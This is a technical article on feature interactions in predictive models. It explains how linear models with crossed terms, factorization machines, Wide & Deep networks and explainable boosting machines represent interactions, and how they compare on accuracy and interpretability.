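# Explicit and implicit feature interactions: glass-box models compared with neural networks on accuracy and transparency

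## What a feature interaction is, and how models carry one

A predictive model estimates an outcome from several inputs, called features. For example, it might estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from their age, blood pressure and smoking history. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Smoking and asbestos exposure are the textbook example. Each raises the risk of lung cancer, and together they raise it by far more than the sum of their separate increases. Words can interact too, as when "not" changes the effect of "good" in a film review.

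The idea of a feature interaction is much older than machine learning. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces it to the 1840s, when John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran farming experiments at Rothamsted in England that covered every combination of the factors under study. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs could give information about interactions, and he developed the analysis of variance, which can detect them. In that tradition an analyst names each joint effect and estimates its size, whereas a neural network forms joint effects during training without anyone naming them.

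Researchers dispute whether a model loses accuracy when every interaction has to appear as a separate term. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, deny that there is any scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another question is what a reader gains from having these terms written out. Much of the evidence on both questions comes from tabular data, meaning tables in which each column is a named feature.

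### Interaction as a failure of additivity

A function f has no interaction between two features if it splits into a sum of two parts, one that ignores the first feature and one that ignores the second. If no such split exists, the features interact. For two binary features, coded 0 for absent and 1 for present, there are four cells to compare, and one number settles the matter:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

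Anything that depends on only one of the features enters this sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and what remains is the interaction. With its terms regrouped, the sum is the effect of the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. This matches the everyday meaning of an interaction.

When features take many values, the contrast must be zero for every pair of values and at every setting of the other features to rule out an interaction. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses the function max(0, x₁ + x₂) as an example of an interaction. With the values 0 and 1, the contrast is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the function looks additive. With −1 and 1, it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. Four points can therefore prove that an interaction exists but can't rule one out. For smooth functions, Friedman and Popescu, in *Predictive learning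 via rule ensembles* (2008), use the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope along one feature changes with the other. The two features interact if the average of its square is greater than zero.

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, define higher-order interactions by the same splitting test. Three features interact jointly if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one of the three. By that test, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ contains three pairwise interactions but none of order three. An example of a third-order interaction is x₁ raised to the power x₂ + x₃. A joint effect of three features also implies an interaction within each of the three pairs, so a search can skip any triple that contains a non-interacting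 pair.

Age and blood pressure interact if high blood pressure adds more risk for an older patient than for a younger one. This is different from correlation, which describes how the two tend to rise together in a population. Features can have an interaction or a correlation without having both.

### The same numbers on different scales

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people with neither of two risk factors, 2% of those with only the first, 3% of those with only the second, and 6% of those with both. The table shows the test results for the risks, their natural logarithms, and their log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p).

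| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% | 2 percentage points |
| Log of risk | −4.61 | −3.91 | −3.51 | −2.81 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −3.89 | −3.48 | −2.75 | about 0.02 |

The two factors interact strongly on the scale of risk itself but not at all on the scale of its logarithm, because one factor doubles the risk, the other triples it, and together they multiply it by six. The log-odds are close to the logarithm of the risk because the disease is rare, so 1 − p is nearly 1.

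Whether two factors interact therefore depends on the scale. If they don't interact on the risk scale, the expected risk for people with both factors is 4%. With no interaction on the log scale it is 6%, and on the log-odds scale about 5.9%. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, work through the consequences for trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. Planners who assume that the treatments do not interact must still choose a scale for that assumption, because the scale determines the event rate they expect among patients who get both treatments, and therefore how many patients they need.

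An interaction can even be positive on one scale and negative on another. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, reproduce lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.50% for both. The interaction is +2.99 in percentage points but negative in ratios, because the combined risk is 0.78 times what the two separate risk ratios would give when multiplied. Asbestos adds about 3.6 points of risk for a smoker and 0.6 for a non-smoker, so clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although the ratios suggest the opposite order. VanderWeele and Knol also note that if two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the ratio scale or both, so finding an interaction on some scale implies little more than that both exposures matter.

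A predictive model's link function sets the scale on which the model adds up its terms. A model of house prices may add in currency. A model of a yes-or-no outcome usually adds in log-odds, which can take any value, and then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. This conversion is nonlinear, so effects that add in log-odds don't generally add in probability. For example, if the baseline log-odds are −4 and each of two factors adds 2, with no joint term, the probability is about 2% with neither factor, 12% with either one alone and 50% with both. On the probability scale, the interaction is 28 percentage points.

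The same effect occurs in survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The standard Cox model adds up feature effects on the logarithm of the hazard, the momentary risk of the event. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that a Cox model with no interactions on that scale has interactions in the hazard and in the survival probability, at least when the features are independent. Any count of a model's interactions should therefore be reported with the scale used.

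### Where four kinds of model keep their interactions

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. In this form, it has no interactions on the scale of its link function. To include one, an analyst adds a crossed term, the product of two features with its own coefficient, as in w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂. With binary features, w₃ is the four-cell contrast. The crossed term identifies which features interact, its coefficient gives the size of the interaction, and deleting the term removes the interaction.

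A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each straight line with a curve. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where E[y] is the expected outcome, g is the link function, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a shape function, a curve learned from the data that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. A GAM in this form can capture a risk that falls in youth and climbs in old age, but it has no interactions on the link scale. Adding a surface f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for a chosen pair turns it into a GA2M. As in the linear model, each interaction occupies a term that a person can point to, though the term is now a surface that needs a plot.

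A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether age exceeds 60, and gives a prediction at each end point. A random forest averages many such trees, while gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that remain. Sorokina and colleagues point out that two features can interact within a tree only if both appear on the same branch, so an ensemble of boosted trees with one test each has no interactions on the scale on which the trees' predictions are added. Features can also share a branch without interacting. If a tree splits on age and then adds the same amount for high blood pressure on both sides, every path tests both features, but the effect of one doesn't depend on the other. Friedman and Popescu warn that effects in separate rules can also cancel, so only the whole sum shows which interactions remain.

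In a neural network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂) from the earlier test is one such unit, and it contains an interaction. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) describes the general pattern, in which interactions arise at hidden units with nonlinear activation functions and later layers carry their influence to the output. The network therefore has no single entry for the joint effect of age and blood pressure, which may depend on a large set of weights, many of which also contribute to other effects.

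Models that exclude interactions are less accurate when the data contain them. Friedman and Popescu built an artificial dataset of 5,000 rows and 100 features, of which eight mattered and five of those interacted. A purely linear model had 0.69 times the error of always guessing the median. Allowing curved effects of single features reduced this to 0.61, and allowing interactions reduced it to 0.49, part of which was noise that no model could remove. The model with interactions was a weighted sum of 351 explicit rules and linear terms, not a neural network. This suggests that explicit interactions can improve predictions, but that there may be a great many of them to read.

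### Glass boxes, black boxes and explanations after the fact

A glass-box model is one whose own terms or rules explain its predictions, such as a linear model, a GAM or a single decision tree. A black-box model, such as a neural network or a large tree ensemble, has parameters that a person cannot read as reasons for its predictions. Rudin and colleagues also use "black box" for formulas that their owners keep secret, even simple ones. The comparison here includes only black boxes that people cannot interpret even with full access to the model.

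For black boxes, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations of a model's behaviour, which a separate method computes after training. One common method fits a small linear model to a network's predictions around a single case. Weld and Bansal (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that such an explanation can accompany whichever model performs best, but it necessarily differs from the way the model operates, so a user has to wonder what it leaves out. Lipton (2016) is less concerned, noting in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an explanation may convey useful information without revealing the mechanism, as people's accounts of their own decisions do.

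Lipton also distinguishes two properties that are both called "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, even when there are too many to hold in mind at once. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) classify small decision trees as simulatable, and linear models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) as decomposable. EBMs are GA2Ms with shape functions built from many small trees.

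The type of model guarantees neither property. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of coefficients can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability also requires inputs that mean something to the reader, such as "diastolic blood pressure" rather than "component 17". Even with meaningful inputs, models that predict equally well may divide the same prediction among their terms in different ways.

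### How the comparisons measure accuracy

The basic measure for numerical outcomes is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared prediction error on cases the model did not see in training. RMSE is in the units of the outcome, so an RMSE in dollars cannot be compared with one in degrees. Sorokina and colleagues therefore divide it by the standard deviation of the outcome. Squaring that ratio and subtracting it from 1 essentially gives R², the share of the outcome's variation that the model accounts for. For example, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of 0.75. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

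Yes-or-no outcomes need a different measure, most often the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Nori and colleagues report an AUC of 0.804 for a logistic regression (a linear model on the log-odds scale) that predicts which telecom customers will leave, so in about 80% of pairs of one customer who left and one who stayed, the one who left got the higher score. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, converting log-odds into probabilities doesn't change it, even though the same conversion changes which interactions exist. AUC also doesn't show whether the probabilities are all too high or all too low.

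Recent benchmarks compare dozens of methods on dozens of datasets and compress the outcome into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data, uses them, and according to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) they were still its main measure in June 2026. Two methods "play" each other on a dataset, or on one split of it into training and test rows. The lower error wins, and a tie gives each side half a win. The ratings are then chosen to fit the record of wins through the formula

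P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or ten wins to one loss. The formula can fit well: in *TILE* (2026), a paper on tables that contain text, the leading method stood 342 points above the strongest baseline, which implies 87.7% wins, and it won 449 of 500 comparisons with one tie.

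Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a benchmark has to choose a reference point for the scale. *TabPFN-3* (2026) follows TabArena in giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000. The ratings are based on errors computed from AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, RMSE for numerical outcomes, and log-loss for outcomes with more than two classes. Log-loss penalizes a model for giving low probability to what actually happened.

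Elo measures how often a method wins, but not by how much. A method that beats another by a tiny margin on nearly every dataset gets a much higher Elo rating, even though the two might be interchangeable in practice. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's error, averaged over datasets. If a method's error is 0.20 and the best is 0.19, its improvability on that dataset is 5%, regardless of how many methods have errors in between.

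## Linear models with crossed terms

A linear model with p features and a crossed term for every pair has the form

prediction = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ βⱼₖxⱼxₖ

The single sum holds the main effects and the double sum holds the crossed terms. For a yes-or-no outcome, the left side is the log-odds.

### Reading a coefficient beside a product

With two features, the terms that contain x₁ can be grouped as (β₁ + β₁₂x₂)x₁. Raising x₁ by one unit therefore changes the prediction by β₁ + β₁₂x₂. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of x₁ when x₂ is zero, and β₁₂ is how much the effect changes for each unit increase in x₂.

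Zero is often a strange value. Suppose a model computes a health score from age in years and systolic blood pressure as 20 − 1.0 × age + 0.1 × pressure + 0.01 × age × pressure. The −1.0 seems to mean that the score falls with age, but it applies only to patients with a blood pressure of zero. At a pressure of 120, each year adds −1.0 + 0.01 × 120 = 0.2 points, and at 150 it adds 0.5. Subtracting a typical value from each feature before multiplying, known as centring, gives coefficients that describe typical patients:

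| Features entered as | Constant | Age | Pressure | Age × pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, pressure | 20 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Age, pressure − 120 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Age − 60, pressure − 120 | 44 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

All three rows are the same model, so each gives a 70-year-old with a pressure of 140 a score of 62. Centring either variable changes the coefficient of the other, while the crossed coefficient stays at 0.01. A significance test on the age coefficient in the top row would test whether age matters for people with a blood pressure of zero. In every row, a test on the crossed coefficient would test whether the effect of age varies with pressure.

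The formula β₁ + β₁₂x₂ also gives an effect of x₁ at values of x₂ that hardly occur in the data. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, re-examined a 2009 political science study of whether approval from the UN Security Council increases the public's rally behind a US president during a military dispute. The study multiplied UN approval by a measure of how close US policy preferences were to the Council's, from −1 (furthest apart) to 0, and concluded that approval helps most when the two are far apart. There were almost no disputes below −0.7, and the approved ones clustered around −0.5. Liu and colleagues found that six approved disputes produced almost the whole slope, which the straight line extended into a region with almost no data.

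The coefficient of a crossed term can also reflect the effect of a product omitted from the model. If smokers tend to have high blood pressure, and the model includes age × pressure but not age × smoking, the coefficient of age × pressure will partly reflect the effect of age × smoking. Including more products helps protect against this, but their number grows quickly with the number of features.

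### How many products there are, and how to choose among them

A model with p features has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs and p(p − 1)(p − 2)/6 possible triples. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. With 10,000 features, a modest number in genetics, there are about 50 million pairs.

Including every crossed term can make a linear model's predictions less accurate than including none. In *GAM(L)A*, Flachaire, Hacheme and colleagues (2022) predicted house prices from 506 Boston records with 13 features. A linear model with squares and cubes had a mean squared error of 16.0 on held-out records. Adding all 78 pairwise products raised the error to 24.1, slightly worse than that of a model with only linear terms.

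The oldest remedy is for an analyst who knows the subject to choose by hand the few products that make sense, and a reader can ask for the reason behind each. In the Boston data, for example, other economists had argued that effects differ between the city and its suburbs. When Flachaire and colleagues added a city indicator, some of their models improved slightly and others got slightly worse. Choosing by hand also misses any interaction that nobody suspects.

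The LASSO automates the choice. It picks the coefficients that minimize

½ Σ (actual − predicted)² + λ Σ |β|

where the second sum, known as an L1 penalty, grows with the absolute size of every coefficient except the constant. The setting λ determines how much size costs. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features on a common scale, the penalty moves each ordinary coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and stops it there. If that amount is 0.5, coefficients of 2.0, 0.7 and −0.3 become 1.5, 0.2 and 0, so the third term drops out of the model. A penalty on squared coefficients would shrink all three in proportion and remove none. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means holding out parts of the training data in turn and keeping the value that predicts them best.

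The LASSO penalty makes the surviving coefficients too small, so some analysts use the LASSO only to select terms and then refit those terms without a penalty. Centring is harmless without a penalty, but with one it can change which terms survive, because the penalty depends on the size of the main effects and centring changes that size. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, therefore standardised every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before multiplying.

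### Admitting a product only with its main effects

The LASSO may keep a product of two features and drop the features themselves. Many statisticians forbid this. Strong hierarchy allows a product only if both of its main effects are in the model, while weak hierarchy requires at least one.

The main argument for hierarchy is that moving a variable's zero point, as centring does, changes the main effect of the variable it interacts with. Suppose a model contains the term 0.2 × humidity × temperature in degrees Celsius and no main effect of humidity. Written in Fahrenheit, the same model has one: 0.111 × humidity × temperature − 3.56 × humidity. The main effect was missing only because Celsius puts its zero at the freezing point of water. Unless a scale's zero has a special meaning for the outcome, there is no reason to expect the other variable's main effect to be exactly zero there.

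Another argument for strong hierarchy is that it can reduce the number of features someone has to measure. Ten terms that obey strong hierarchy can come from just four features, as four main effects and six products, while ten products without main effects can involve 20 features. Bien and colleagues tested this on 572 samples of Italian olive oil, predicting from eight fatty acids whether a sample came from Southern Apulia. With five nonzero coefficients, their hierarchical method used four of the acids on average, and the LASSO over all pairs used six.

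Their method requires the absolute sizes of each feature's interaction coefficients to add up to no more than the size of its main effect, though they loosen this limit somewhat to make the computation tractable. *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* (Lim and Hastie, 2013) instead groups each product with its own copies of the two main effects and uses a penalty that keeps or removes each group as a whole.

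Hierarchy makes interactions without main effects harder to find. Suppose two features are coded −1 and +1, and the outcome depends only on whether they match. The product of the features describes the outcome perfectly, but neither feature has any effect on average, so a search that starts from large main effects gives the pair no priority. The hierarchical LASSO also becomes computationally prohibitive with a relatively large number of predictors, according to *Are we far from correctly inferring gene interaction networks with Lasso?* (2015). For large problems, Lim and Hastie first screen the features to get a shorter list of candidates.

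### Crossed categories and hashing

A linear model represents a categorical feature such as occupation with a 0-or-1 indicator for each value. A crossed term is the product of two indicators, which is 1 only when both values are present. Crossing 50 states with 1,000 occupations creates 50,000 crossed terms from two features.

In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) set out to build a spam filter that adapted to each of 433,167 webmail users, because a newsletter that one person wants may be spam to another. Their 3.2 million emails contained 40 million distinct words, so crossing users with words gives roughly 16 trillion possible terms.

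They used a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into a number within a chosen range. The filter enters each word of an email twice, once as it stands and once joined to the user's identity. It hashes both versions to slot numbers and adds up the coefficients stored in those slots. Nobody has to list the possible crosses in advance, and memory depends only on the number of slots. When two crosses land in the same slot, which is called a collision, they share one coefficient. A second hash function gives each entry a plus or minus sign, so the errors from collisions cancel on average.

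With about 4.2 million slots (22-bit slot numbers), the personalized filter let through 30% less spam than one filter shared by everyone, when both wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate mail. At that size, hashing did not measurably hurt the shared filter. In later work on advertising, *Feature embedding in click-through rate prediction* (2022) likewise calls the loss from collisions negligible when there are enough slots, and *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023) notes that collisions in advertising generally act as a regularizer, reducing overfitting.

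The spam filter has almost four million possible crosses for every slot. Most of them never occur, but a stored coefficient no longer corresponds to one user and one word, so a person who inspects it can't tell what it represents. Although the model is still linear, it has lost much of the transparency that makes a linear model a glass box.

### Pairs that the data rarely or never contain

Hashing saves memory but adds no evidence about rare pairs. The coefficient of a crossed category is estimated only from rows in which both values occur. If an advertisement has a true click rate of 2% on some website and appears there ten times, there is an 82% chance that nobody clicks. Fitting a logistic regression without a penalty would then push the pair's coefficient towards minus infinity, while a penalty would keep it close to zero, so that the crossed term contributes little.

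*Factorization Machines* (Rendle, 2010) illustrates the extreme case with seven film ratings. Alice rated Titanic 5, Notting Hill 3 and Star Wars 1. Bob rated Star Wars 4 and Star Trek 5, and Charlie rated Titanic 1 and Star Wars 5. Alice has not rated Star Trek, so a model with a separate coefficient for each pair of user and film has no data for estimating that pair's coefficient, and the LASSO or any similar penalty leaves it at zero. The model then predicts her rating from how generously she rates in general and how well people like Star Trek. Nearly every prediction in a real rating system is of this kind, because people seldom rate the same film twice.

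*Evaluating Deep Vs. Wide & Deep Learners As Contextual Bandits* (2022), which studies promotional emails, points out that with enough data on every pair of customer and campaign, a linear model with crossed terms would be sufficient and a neural network would add nothing. But new customers and campaigns keep arriving, and each brings pairs with no history, so collecting more data doesn't always solve the problem.

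### Factorization machines

Rendle's solution was to stop treating the coefficients of different pairs as unrelated. A factorization machine gives each feature i a short list of k learned numbers, the vector vᵢ, and uses the inner product of two vectors as the coefficient of their pair:

prediction = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ

The inner product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. In this model, each user and each film is a 0-or-1 feature with its own vector. Bob liked both Star Wars and Star Trek, so training tends to give the two films similar vectors. Alice never rated Star Trek, but her low rating of Star Wars shapes her vector, so its inner product with Star Trek's vector is also low. Suppose Star Wars has the vector (1, 0.2), Star Trek (1.1, 0.1) and Alice (−1, 0.5). Her coefficient is then −0.9 with Star Wars and −1.05 with Star Trek.

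The model also has far fewer parameters. With 10,000 features, a separate coefficient for each pair would require 49,995,000 parameters, while vectors of length 10 require 100,000. A factorization machine with long enough vectors can reproduce any set of pair coefficients, but Rendle recommends short vectors for sparse data because the restriction makes each pair's estimate draw on data from other pairs.

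An algebraic identity makes it possible to compute the prediction without summing over all pairs. The square of a sum contains each squared term once and the product of each pair twice, as in (a + b + c)² = a² + b² + c² + 2(ab + ac + bc). The sum of the pairwise products is therefore half the difference between the square of the sum and the sum of the squares. For 1, 2 and 3, that is (36 − 14)/2 = 11, which equals 2 + 3 + 6.

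To apply this, write out the inner product as a sum over the k positions in the vectors, with vᵢ,f for the number in position f of vector vᵢ. At each position, the quantities to pair up are vᵢ,f xᵢ, so

Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ = ½ Σf [ (Σᵢ vᵢ,f xᵢ)² − Σᵢ vᵢ,f² xᵢ² ]

Each sum inside the brackets runs once over the n features, and there are k positions, so the work grows with k × n instead of n². Features equal to zero contribute nothing, so they can be skipped. In the film example, each row has only one nonzero user and one nonzero film, however many the system contains. *Factorization Machines with Regularization for Sparse Feature Interactions* (2020) notes that with a separate coefficient for each pair, time grows with the square of the number of nonzero features and storage with the square of the number of all features.

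Rendle extends the method to interactions among three or more features, but people typically stop at order two or three, according to *Multi-way Interacting Regression via Factorization Machines* (2017).

A factorization machine is partly readable. Anyone can compute the coefficient for Alice and Star Trek and compare it with others. But the model doesn't store that coefficient separately, so an editor who thinks it is wrong can't delete it without changing Alice's vector or the film's, which also changes the coefficients of many other pairs. The numbers in a vector don't have names either, a problem that becomes much larger with images and text.

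Sharing evidence can also make a model overgeneralize. Most pairs of users and niche products should have no interaction, but inner products of learned vectors are almost never exactly zero. A separate crossed term captures a specific exception better, provided that the exception occurs often enough to learn.

### Wide & Deep at Google Play

Cheng, Koc and colleagues (2016), in *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems*, describe a model that Google used to recommend apps in its Play store, which then had over a billion users and over a million apps. The model combined crossed terms with a neural network to estimate the probability that a user would install an app shown to them.

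The "wide" half was a linear model with hand-designed crossed terms. Each term paired an app the user had installed with the app on display. For example, one term equalled 1 if the user had Netflix and the store was showing Pandora. Such terms capture combinations that occur often in the logs but give no information about combinations that never occurred. Engineers can use coarser crosses, such as installed video apps with displayed music apps, but they have to choose these by hand too.

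The "deep" half was a neural network that turned each categorical feature into a learned vector of 32 numbers, joined these vectors with the numerical features into a list of about 1,200 numbers, and passed the list through three hidden layers. The model added the log-odds from the two halves, which were trained together on more than 500 billion examples. Because of this joint training, the wide half needed only a few crosses to correct the network's weaknesses.

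For three weeks, the team showed each model's recommendations to a different random 1% of users. The control was the existing system, a highly optimized logistic regression with many crossed terms. The team also measured AUC on logged data held out from training.

| Model | AUC on logged data | App installs compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Wide only (control) | 0.726 | 0% |
| Deep only | 0.722 | +2.9% |
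| Wide & Deep | 0.728 | +3.9% |

The network alone ranked the logged cases slightly worse than the linear model with crossed terms did, but it led to more installs from real users. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the logs contain only apps that earlier systems had shown, whereas a live system can try new combinations and learn from the response. If so, logged data understate the value of generalizing to unseen pairs. The combined model's gain over the network alone, about 1%, was statistically significant, so the hand-made crosses still added something that the network had not learned. These results come from one product at one company, and the networks of 2016 were much weaker than today's. Still, the linear model was a strong baseline that engineers had tuned for production.

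The combined model is harder to interpret than its wide half alone. The coefficient for Netflix and Pandora is still visible, but the network can also learn a joint effect of the two apps, so the coefficient may be only part of their interaction in the full model.

### Thresholds and curves

Even with unlimited data, the product of two numerical features can represent only one kind of interaction. A crossed term's four-cell contrast equals β₁₂ times the change in x₁ times the change in x₂, wherever the four cells lie. In the health score, going from age 40 to 50 and from a pressure of 110 to 120 gives the same contrast as going from 70 to 80 and from 160 to 170. If the danger starts only above age 60 and a pressure of 140, a single product spreads the danger over the whole range. A single product also can't describe an effect of age that first grows with blood pressure and then shrinks.

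The usual fix is to transform the features before crossing them. Binning replaces a number with indicators for ranges, and the cross of "over 60" with "over 140" then expresses the threshold exactly. Binning can also show that a simple product is wrong. Liu and colleagues reanalysed a 2006 study of how holding presidential elections close to legislative ones affects the number of parties that compete. With a single product, the effect appeared to rise steadily with the number of presidential candidates, a weighted count that can be fractional. With separate estimates by range, the effect was small and negative for up to three candidates, clearly negative between three and four, and close to zero above that. A smoother method also found a dip, but between 0.5 and 2 candidates, so the evidence against a straight line is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. In another study they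 reanalysed, on partisan identity and anger, the flexible estimate almost matched the straight line, so the simple product was good enough.

Splitting ten features into five bins each turns their 45 pairs into 1,125 crossed cells, with fewer rows in each. Binning also makes predictions jump at the bin edges, so a patient aged 60 and one aged 61 may get very different scores. Squares, cubes and logarithms avoid the jumps, but the analyst has to guess the right shape for the relationship.

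A wrong guess also affects which interactions the model appears to contain. When two features are correlated, the square of one resembles their product, so a curve that the model can't fit may show up as a false interaction. Flachaire and colleagues simulated this with ten features, five true products among the 45 possible ones, and several irregular curves deliberately correlated with the features. A LASSO with squares, cubes and products selected 41% of the true products on average and 21% of the false ones. They then fitted flexible curves first, removed what these explained from both the outcome and the products, and ran the LASSO on the remainder. This selected 98% of the true products but also 25% of the false ones. A stricter penalty reduced these shares to 59% and 0.4%. The extra step did not help when the true effects were straight lines.

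The final model by Flachaire and colleagues lets the data determine the curve for each single feature but keeps each interaction as a plain product of two features. Changing one feature in a pair therefore moves the other's marginal-effect curve up or down without altering its shape. They regard this restriction as necessary for people to be able to interpret the model, since a flexible surface for each pair would fit more patterns but could not be interpreted as simply.

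## Additive models with pairwise curves

A generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M, learns a flexible surface for each pair of features it includes, where a linear model has only a product. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum covers single features and, together with the constant, makes an ordinary GAM. The second covers a selected set of pairs. If every fᵢ is a straight line and every fᵢⱼ is a multiple of xᵢxⱼ, this is the linear model with crossed terms again. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed the GA2M because a function of two features can still be drawn as a heat map, with one feature along each axis and a colour for the contribution at each combination of values.

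### What a curve and a heat map add

A coefficient gives one slope for the whole range of a feature, while a curve can bend, level off or jump. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) fitted a GAM to predict the strength of 1,030 concrete samples. The curve for cement content was nearly straight, but those for water content and age were not. The best GAM had an RMSE of 4.89 on this dataset, compared with 10.43 for a linear model.

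The product of two features can be replaced with a learned surface, drawn as a heat map. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, modelled the number of bike-share rentals. On working days, rentals peaked at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while at weekends and on holidays demand was steady through the afternoon. The product of hour and working day can't produce this pattern because it only changes the slope of the line for hour. The learned surface for this pair, together with a curve for temperature, accounted for 84% of the variation in rentals.

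Each shape function is usually shifted to average zero over the training data, and β₀ holds the overall level. A positive value on a curve or heat map then raises the prediction relative to the baseline.

### How an EBM learns its curves

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the GA2M built from small trees. To train one, the software first sorts each feature's values into bins. The default limits are 1,024 bins for a feature's curve and 64 per feature for a heat map, according to the reference page for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. Each shape function is a table with one number per bin, and all the numbers start at zero.

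The next step fits a tiny tree, by default with a single cut, to the current errors using only one feature. Suppose the best cut on age is at 60, and the model's predictions are on average 2 units too low for patients above it and 1 unit too high for those below. The algorithm applies only a fraction of each correction, set by a learning rate that is 0.04 by default for numerical outcomes, so it raises the bins above 60 by 0.08 and lowers those below by 0.04. It then recomputes the errors and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle for up to thousands of rounds. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for a given feature add up to a function of that feature alone.

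Nori and colleagues explain that fitting the features in rotation, in small steps, makes their order irrelevant and reduces the problems caused by correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, the model splits the credit between them, whereas with large steps it would give most of the credit to whichever came first. The trees also have to be small. In the 2012 experiments by Lou and colleagues, GAMs for numerical outcomes had 4% less error on average when built from two-leaf trees than when built from smooth curves, but 9% more when built from 16-leaf trees, because those fitted noise.

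InterpretML's default was pure rotation until February 2024. Training now takes ten "greedy" steps, which favour the features expected to bring the largest improvement, for every step in rotation. It also begins with heavily regularized rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. According to InterpretML, these changes may alter the learned graphs as well as improve accuracy, so two versions of the software can produce different curves from the same data.

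Training stops when the error on held-out rows no longer improves. By default, the software repeats training on 16 different samples of the rows and averages the resulting tables. This averaging, called bagging, smooths the curves, and the spread among the 16 versions gives error bars.

The pairs are added only after the main effects have been fitted. Caruana (2020) describes the steps in lecture slides: the procedure freezes the main effects, computes the residuals (the errors that remain), ranks all pairs by how well they match the residuals, lets the user decide how many to keep, and fits those with the same boosting procedure. Lou and colleagues had considered adding one pair at a time and refitting the entire model after each, but this takes too long on large datasets.

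Fitting a pair requires a slightly different tree. Once the main effects are fitted, no single cut on either feature reduces the error much, so an ordinary tree would choose its first cut almost at random. Lou and colleagues therefore tried every cut on one feature and, for each side of that cut, found the best cut on the other feature. They repeated this with the features swapped and kept the best combination of cuts.

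To make a prediction, the finished model looks up one number per term instead of evaluating the trees, adds these numbers and applies the inverse link function to the total.

The number of pairs is a compromise between accuracy and readability. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* guide says that accuracy on numerical outcomes is best with about 25 to 50 times as many pairs as features, but that this is usually too many to interpret. With 100 features, it would mean including between about half and all of the 4,950 possible pairs.

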